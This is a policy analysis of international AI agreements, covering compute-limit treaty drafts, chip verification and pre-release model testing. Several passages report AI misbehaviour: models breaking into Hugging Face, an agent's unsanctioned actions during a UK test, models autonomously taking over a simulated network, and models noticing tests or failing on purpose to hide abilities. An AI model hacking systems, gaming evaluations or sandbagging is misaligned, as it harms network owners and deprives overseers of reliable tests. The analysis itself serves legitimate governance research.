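Some of the seven cases support each side. China stopped its CFC-11 factories without sanctions, and European regulators dealt with the 737 MAX through extra checks, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. But Canada left Kyoto when complying became expensive, and bank regulators relaxed their rules even though they could see each other doing it. In these cases, consultation worked when complying was cheap, but openness didn't stop governments from abandoning or weakening rules that had become expensive.

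### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Some writers think that governments will accept expensive rules only after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that rivalry makes binding AI rules nearly impossible today and that a crisis could open a brief window for them. It adds four conditions: leaders must present the event as a shared crisis, some authority must have the legitimacy to act quickly, institutions must already exist, and the main players' incentives must line up. The paper therefore recommends that governments draft treaties in advance. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) says more bluntly that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", though he accepts that the ozone treaty came quickly.

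| Shock | What followed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, August 1945 | Baruch's plan, June 1946 | 10 months | No agreement |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines, February 1978 | 45 months | Voluntary limits, with a later exception for India |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | Held |
| Discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years | Voluntary; in force in more than 140 states |
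| Financial crash, 2008 | Basel III, completed in 2017 | 9 years | Governments are softening it |
| None | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | n/a | Did not hold |

The ozone hole is the most disputed case. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery spurred governments to add controls, but Benedick calls the treaty preventive. During the talks, most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit their models, and thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that governments had adopted a framework convention two months before the discovery became public. The news probably made agreement easier but did not decide it. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole came in March 1988, after the signing, and Benedick reports that governments then moved quickly to tighten the treaty. The discovery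 did most to strengthen a treaty that already existed, which fits the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues to prepare early.

Reactor sellers responded to India's nuclear test within a year, but they demanded safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The 2008 crash met nearly all the conditions. Major economies suffered at once, regulators understood the cause, and the Basel Committee already existed. The committee still took nine years to complete its standards, and by then banks had recovered enough to resist them.

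Fear can also build without a disaster. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted nuclear inspections because they believed the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable, and cites President Kennedy's estimate of at least a one-in-three chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis ended without a nuclear attack, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature six years later.

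Other shocks achieved little. Even the atomic bombings produced no agreement between Washington and Moscow. In autumn 2001, weeks after the biological weapons talks collapsed, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but Washington did not return to the protocol. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 met few of those conditions. It directly hurt one company, and the declarations and alert channel that followed do not require anyone to limit or test a model.

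## An agreement on computing power

Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft AI treaties before a crisis makes them urgent. Researchers outside government have already drafted several, most of which would limit compute.

### Why the drafts count chips

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes limits on compute as a stand-in for limits on capability. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building AI smarter than humans at everything, because it expects such AI to cause human extinction.

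Few companies can make the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training needs. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory the chips use. A government that wanted a secret supply of chips would have to reproduce much of this chain.

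Ownership is concentrated too. An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of the computing power that the UN scientific panel counted. But the panel counted only the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its figures include little information about small or secret sites.

Chips are harder to police than uranium in one respect. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft because material is missing, but a chip that has trained a banned model is still in its rack. Chip inspectors would have to find out what the chips had computed as well as where they were.

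### A draft ban above 10^24 FLOP

The MIRI draft would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing models.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
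| Smaller training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve them on site |
| The smallest training runs | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent | Only at a registered and monitored site |

The ban would cover models well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes its numbers as best guesses.

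Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it to a declared site and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. But it is stricter than the American rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which sets a threshold about 47 times higher.

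The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. Other states could join the agreement, but at first they would have no vote on the council. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the thresholds for up to 30 days in an emergency.

Any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because its council can stop a challenge inspection but does not have to approve it. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services, and on whistleblowers, to whom other parties would offer asylum.

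The same veto weakens the penalties. The council can demand more monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions, but apparently not without the violator's agreement if the violator is one of the two founding members. As a last resort, any party could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved without asking the council first, and the others would promise not to retaliate. This threat might be credible against a small state but probably not against a nuclear power, because carrying it out would also hurt the punisher, the problem Barrett describes. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but most inspections there stopped after the strikes.

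The draft tries to discourage withdrawal mainly by reducing what a state could gain from it. A party would need the council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment to another party, and that consent would depend partly on the risk that the buyer later withdraws. The council could also cap yearly chip production so that no state could build up a stockpile and then quit. Members normally could not sell chips or equipment to states outside the agreement, much as the ozone treaty cut off trade in CFCs. A state that left would still face the threat of force, as would states that never joined.

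### Proposals with higher thresholds

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, launched a report in Geneva that proposes a much narrower rule. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) summarises it. The rule would apply to models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and are far more capable than earlier models. It would cover four dangers: cyber attacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and models that their operators cannot control. Developers could still train such models, but they would have to test them before release and report serious incidents.

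The bottom of that band is 100 times the compute at which MIRI would ban training. Governments already use similar numbers, so negotiators could agree on a definition fairly quickly. South Korea's AI law refers to about 10^26 FLOP, a Chinese standards framework has a tier near the same mark, and a bipartisan American bill drafted in June 2026 is meant to set a similar threshold. But these are national rules or drafts, which each government can change alone.

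Other proposals fall between these two. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built on existing chip export controls. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight of AI projects above a compute threshold, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

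In November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly made a two-part case for restraint. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* proposes limits, verifiable by governments and auditable by outsiders, on developing and deploying frontier models. In the repeated game described earlier, mutual restraint is rational only if each state is patient enough, can detect cheating in time, and cares about more than its lead over the other. The proposal in Part II therefore matters more, because the argument in Part I fails without good verification.

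### How long a secret run would take

The H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second. At about 40 percent of that speed, it does 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 such chips would then take

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19 × 100,000) ≈ 29 days,

and on 10,000 chips about 290 days. The last column of the table gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues on whether other governments could find a site of each size.

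| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | Yes, from its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 78 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 78 years | 780 years | Difficult |

A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce. To break a 10^26 limit within a year, a government would need almost 8,000 chips, close to the number that intelligence services can probably find. It would need only about 80 to break a 10^24 limit in that time, and those would fit in a small room. This is why the MIRI draft has to require registration of clusters as small as 16 chips, and why its verification is so intrusive.

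A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26 run between two of the draft's 90-day updates. Even the one-month detection goal that nuclear inspectors set for separated plutonium would be slightly too slow. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring at declared sites.

Late discovery would also do more damage than it does in the simple game. There, the cheater's extra gain ends when the other side finds out, but a trained model does not disappear. Suppose it stays worth k to the cheater in every round after discovery. The condition for compliance changes from δ^L ≥ 0.50 to

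δ^L ≥ 2/(4 − k).

With k = 1 the right-hand side rises to 0.67. With k = 2 it reaches 1, and the threat of ending the agreement no longer deters anyone who discounts the future. Real models lose value as better ones appear, so k would probably shrink over time. But if both sides have stopped training better models, the illegal model could stay ahead for years. Inspectors therefore need to find an illegal training run before it finishes.

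### How inspectors could check

Governments could start with chip records by requiring owners to report their chips and comparing those reports with sales records and factory output. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring new chips from the factory to the data centre. They also want governments to find existing chips, because a hidden project needs only a certain number, even if that is a small share of the world's stock. American export licences already record some sales abroad, but no international register of AI chips exists.

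The next step is to inspect data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and stay long enough to check that nobody moved them. Governments already keep inspectors on site in other industries at home. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. No government has let foreign inspectors do the same at an AI data centre, and military sites would be the hardest to open. The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at those sites, which other parties might see as a loophole.

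Instruments could monitor a site between visits. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines. A site with 10,000 would be harder to identify, because an ordinary factory might also use 7 megawatts. Network traffic is more revealing because, with 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Inspectors could limit the cables between chips so that a data centre could run models for customers but not train large ones. New ways of training across slow connections would make this limit ineffective, so the draft restricts research on them.

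Eventually, chips could report how they are being used. War on the Rocks, an American outlet for defence analysis, describes hardware that uses cryptography to prove how it was used without revealing the secret details of a training run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that such mechanisms would take two to five years to become secure against a competent state that cheats covertly. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until the technology works, they propose keeping inspectors on site or making sure the chips are switched off.

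| Method | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Export licences, company sales records | An international register, monitoring of chip factories |
| Inspection | National inspectors in other industries | Foreign inspectors in AI data centres |
| Power and network monitoring | Satellite images, companies' own meters | Shared instruments, limits on cables |
| Checks on the chips | Early research | Tamper-resistant reports, remote shutdown |
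| Audits of compute use | Companies' own logs | Independent checks of those logs |

The audits in the last row would check how a company divides its compute, rather than cap the size of single runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and let outside auditors check the reports. An agreement could then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and serving customers then takes 51 percent.

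Dean and Larsen think the basic version of these audits would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to slow a company down, but not to enforce a cap. In a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which could train a 10^26 FLOP model in 48 days. Lifland also points out that the main weakness of almost any such limit is that a company can do the forbidden work on chips nobody monitors; audits therefore depend on nearly complete chip records.

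Chinese and foreign researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to turn general promises into claims that the other side can check. It concludes that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as contact with officials and companies in both countries.

Governments do not have to wait for every verification method to work. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground explosions, the one kind that would have required intrusive checks, according to War on the Rocks. A first agreement on compute could similarly cover only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, which need sites that others can probably see. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted and would become more dangerous over time.

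### Unequal starting points and China's own chips

A cap on the size of training runs favours whoever is behind, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. Other parts of their draft favour the United States. They would restrict research into better chips and chipmaking methods, allow limits on chip production, and give Washington a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment to China. China, with about 15 percent of the computing power in the largest machines, would be held in second place for as long as the agreement lasted. That would fail the test of fairness set by Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister.

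Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and thinks Washington should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Similar pressure helped bring Japan into the Basel bank accord. But a government that joins under threat has a reason to leave once the threat weakens. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Negotiators could avoid this mistake by letting China's monitored stock of chips grow towards an agreed share, though American officials who prize their lead would resist this.

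China's own chip industry makes the bargain more urgent. While Chinese companies depend on Nvidia and TSMC, foreign sales records show roughly how many good chips they have. American chip controls are speeding up their switch to domestic chips, which those records don't cover. As they switch, an agreement would need monitors inside Chinese chip factories, which Beijing regards as central to its independence.

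Other countries, such as France or India, would object that the MIRI draft bars them from training frontier models and gives them no vote on when the ban ends. They could keep running existing models on monitored chips, and they would lose access to new chips if they stayed out of the agreement. This might be enough to persuade a country with no frontier ambitions to join. But a country with a company like Mistral would give up more than the ozone treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention required of most parties.

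### Better algorithms and smaller runs

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If this continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The hidden run on 10,000 chips would then last 32 days instead of 290. After a little more than four years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and 1,000 chips could train the model in a month. A fixed threshold would still be easy to verify by then but would no longer prevent much.

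There are two remedies, and both would be hard to enforce. One is to lower the thresholds each year, which means monitoring ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers. The MIRI draft would instead restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Its supporters estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers between them, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. But a handful of people can develop a new method on common hardware, and inspectors would have to judge what the work was for, a difficulty that biological weapons inspectors also face.

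The draft also assumes that existing models, however many chips they run on, cannot do much to help create better ones. That was reasonable in August 2025, but in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to slow, if necessary, "automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. If permitted models can do the forbidden research, inspectors have to examine what those models are being used for, which reveals far more about a company than counting its chips. Delaying an agreement therefore makes it harder to verify.

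### Whether limits give up a lead

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues against binding limits because American dominance in AI is a national security asset and rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or move ahead. McBride and Thierer also expect states to cheat when their security is at stake. They argue that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would not grant.

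The objection about access is weaker for compute than for the vaguer goals of safety and fairness that McBride and Thierer mostly criticise. Counting chips and measuring network traffic reveal little about a model. But the MIRI draft calls for more, including all the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and companies would reasonably fear for their trade secrets. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would expose far fewer projects.

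The objection about the lead depends on whether the limits are mutual. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that even a purely American slowdown would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but the effect would fade as Chinese developers came to rely on their own research. It also would not reassure a government that fears the last six months of a race most.

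A mutual limit on computing power removes a rival's chance to overtake, provided each side can see that the other is obeying it. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce. This would address the concerns of officials who fear being cheated, but even perfect verification would not persuade those who want the lead for its own sake.

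## An agreement on testing frontier models

A limit on compute applies before anyone knows what a model can do. Under a testing agreement, developers would keep training, and someone would examine each finished model before its public release. Washington would not have to give up its lead, which makes testing easier to accept than a cap. But an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, produces information that companies and governments often want to keep private.

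### Who tests frontier models now

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models that companies agree to share. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Tanner and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026.

The two bodies belong to a network that also includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The removal of "safety" from the name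 is weak evidence of crowding out, since the testing has continued.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began by running the same tests and comparing the results. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model standard questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The network reports that the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be, because these can change a score. A later exercise examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member except the United States as a participant. Another exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

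In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guide, for independent testers. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing benchmarks, keeping scores comparable, and elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools to get a model's best performance. Testers who do this poorly can make a dangerous model look harmless.

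China has its own testers. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, have written a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release, and the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards is moving in the same direction, according to GCSP. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, launched an initiative on shared evaluation at a United Nations summit in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks. China and the United States therefore each have partners for developing tests, but no forum where their official testers work together.

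### The American early-access window

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. Its only stated use for the 30 days is to decide, through a classified process, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so other governments may suspect it will use early access to prepare cyber operations as well as to check models for danger.

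The White House met its 1 August deadline for the detailed framework but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently did not stop OpenAI from letting UK AISI test an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

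### The terms of a testing agreement

Negotiators would first have to decide which models to cover. A compute threshold is an easy way to pick candidates. The secret American list of covered models would not work because other governments could not check it. The agreement would also need to specify when testing must happen. Companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, so a testing requirement that begins at release would miss a model that causes harm inside the laboratory or escapes from it.

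Choosing who runs the tests is harder. A company knows its own model best but wants a good result. A national institute is more independent, though its government may want the same result if the company is a national champion. Foreign testers would not share these biases, but they would learn a great deal about the model. Euratom and the IAEA reached a compromise on nuclear inspections in which Euratom kept its own inspectors and the IAEA checked their work. An AI agreement could likewise leave testing to each government's institute and let observers from a third country watch or repeat part of it.

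Testers also need secure facilities. UK AISI has published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. In October 2026 it described security changes to its test environment and the work that remained. A new international body would need the same protection before receiving any model.

Governments would then have to divide up the results. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold biological and cyber test questions and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing those could help criminals, and developers might train on the questions, which would spoil the test. One workable division would be:

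| Who receives the report | What they learn | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The home government's testers | Full results, with safeguards on and off | How the company trained the model |
| Other governments in the agreement | The method, whether the model crossed an agreed danger level, and the remedy | Attack steps, test questions, ways around safeguards |
| The public | A summary and the conditions of the test | The same details, and anything that would help a thief |

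The agreement must also specify what happens after a bad result. It could require the developer to fix the model and retest it, release it only to vetted customers, or withhold it. Otherwise, a developer could find a danger in testing and still release the model the next day without breaking the agreement. Washington's improvised order against Anthropic in June had the opposite fault, because the company did not know beforehand which finding would make it lose its foreign customers.

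### A simulated company network

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The test uses a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The model starts with some access and has to take over the network without human help. The institute had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier networks, but it planted none in this one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

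| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

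The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the test does not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than planned. The test still shows that hackers who stole one of these models or got past its safeguards would have a cheap and capable attacker.

### One result, two readers

The result is a warning for defenders, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. The result also gave outside support to OpenAI's decision to rate both newer models "Critical" for cyber risk, a rating a company might be tempted to soften.

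A hostile intelligence service can learn from the same table which models are worth stealing, what an attack on a hardened network costs, and how much one company improved between two generations. Rival developers can learn how far behind they are. UK AISI also measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. UK AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the newest jumps. Defenders can use the estimate to plan repairs, but attackers can also use it to work out how long they must wait for a comparable open model.

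Withholding the numbers would not fully solve the problem, because the tester also gets the model. For four days in November, UK AISI staff had an unreleased American model with its cyber safeguards off, which on this evidence is close to having a weapon. Washington can tolerate this from a close ally, but it would not give the same model to a Chinese institute, nor would Beijing give one to the NSA.

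### What Anthropic withheld

The most thorough outside look inside a frontier company shows how secrecy limits what others can learn from a test. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company gave it data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

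Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been cut and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

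The outside check still changed what the public knew. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A foreign government that relied on the public report would not have known this.

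Secrecy mattered much less in an earlier METR study. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four direct competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all let METR assess the danger from AI agents that they used internally. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. They were probably more open because a competitor learns little about building a better agent from evidence that one might misbehave, but learns a lot from evidence about the pace of research. Negotiators should therefore ask companies about dangers and, where possible, not about methods. But when the danger is that AI is speeding up AI research, the evidence of that danger is itself a trade secret.

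An AI tester could report only whether a model crossed an agreed level, much as chemical weapons inspectors can do with a sample. This would work for tests with a clear result, such as whether a model takes over a network, but it would work badly for evidence as ambiguous as METR's.

### How tests can mislead

A model that notices a situation looks artificial may behave differently during a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Volkswagen programmed the diesel cars it sold between 2009 and 2015 to recognise an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. METR (2026) raised the concern about models in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The concern applies most to tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or exceeds its instructions. It hardly weakens the Zero Energy result, since a model cannot take over a network without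 the ability to do so. But a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose, so a reassuring result is less reliable than an alarming one.

Simple arithmetic points the same way. Twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt, because a model that succeeded only three times in four would have such a streak about 3 percent of the time (0.75^12 ≈ 0.03). Now suppose a model can take over a network in only one attempt out of 20. It would fail all 12 runs, and so pass the safety test, with probability

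0.95^12 ≈ 0.54.

An attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99.

One hundred runs would cost about $16,800 at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. An agreement needs to specify the number of runs as well as the test, because a government could otherwise get a clean result by stopping early.

Tests also go out of date. METR found in November that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 2.6-fold in the five months UK AISI spent building Zero Energy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. An agreement that named particular tests would be obsolete before most parliaments had ratified it, so the parties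 would need a technical committee that could replace tests without a new treaty.

Finally, Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC say in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real effects. Real companies have defenders and alarms, but many also have older software and weaker protection than Zero Energy did.

### What rivals can safely share

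*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of safety research would be risky for rivals to do together. It considers four dangers: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

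| Area of work | Example | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software tools | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make biological weapons | Harder |

The reason is that these activities reveal different things. Verification can confirm a claim one side has already made, whereas an evaluation is meant to uncover something new. Testing for biological or nuclear risks also draws on classified knowledge. Writing a protocol mostly means agreeing on what both sides already know. The ranking is the judgement of 22 researchers, who did not test it experimentally and do not advise governments to avoid joint evaluations altogether.

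Rival powers have shared security technology and information before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both sides gained from fewer accidents. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The equivalent for AI would be for countries to write a test together, run it on their own models, and report the results in an agreed format.

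Distrust of the tester is likely to persist even if the tests are well designed. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof of American dominance. However good the evaluation was, no Chinese official would treat the next such report as a neutral safety certificate.

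### Four grades of agreement

The options run from sharing methods to a binding duty to test.

| Grade | What exists in December 2026 | Could it hold now? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | The network's guide; China's separate initiative | Yes, because it costs little |
| Incident notices | A US–China channel with no definition of an incident; some domestic rules | Probably, if governments agree on a definition |
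| Mutual recognition of tests | Joint exercises, but no recognition | Among close allies, for a few tests |
| Binding duty to test before release | Duties in EU law | Not while the United States refuses |

Shared testing methods would be easy to keep but would change little on their own. They matter because every higher grade of agreement depends on them, as the bank capital surcharge depended on an agreed way to measure risk. The American and Chinese governments could start by having their testers comment on each other's testing guides, which would reveal nothing about any model.

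Reporting incidents would require more of governments. GCSP suggests defining an incident to include the theft of a model, cyber attacks by AI that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control, with notice due within about 72 hours. New York's law on frontier AI uses the same deadline. Governments would have to admit embarrassing failures. But many of these incidents would become public anyway, and a state that had given no warning would then look worse.

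Mutual recognition of test results could attract the companies, and agreements have tended to hold when leading firms wanted them. A developer that sells in Europe must evaluate its riskiest models under EU law and may already have shown them to American and British testers, so one accepted set of results would save it time. American aviation officials audited the European authority before relying on its approvals. The AI institutes have already run joint exercises on AI agents and cybersecurity, and a natural next step would be to audit each other's testing. Hacking tests would be a sensible start because their outcomes are clear. However, European officials would have trouble accepting American results produced under a framework they have never read.

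A binding duty to test before release would add little work for the leading developers, because they already test. It is therefore likely to hold if governments adopt it, and would mainly affect careless or hurried companies. Cheating would be fairly easy to spot, because anyone can see when a model is on sale without a test notice, and foreign testers can buy access and repeat the test within days. These checks would be uneven, since anyone can download an open Chinese model and remove its safeguards, but outsiders can examine a closed American one only with its safeguards on. The checks would not cover models that a state keeps for its own use.

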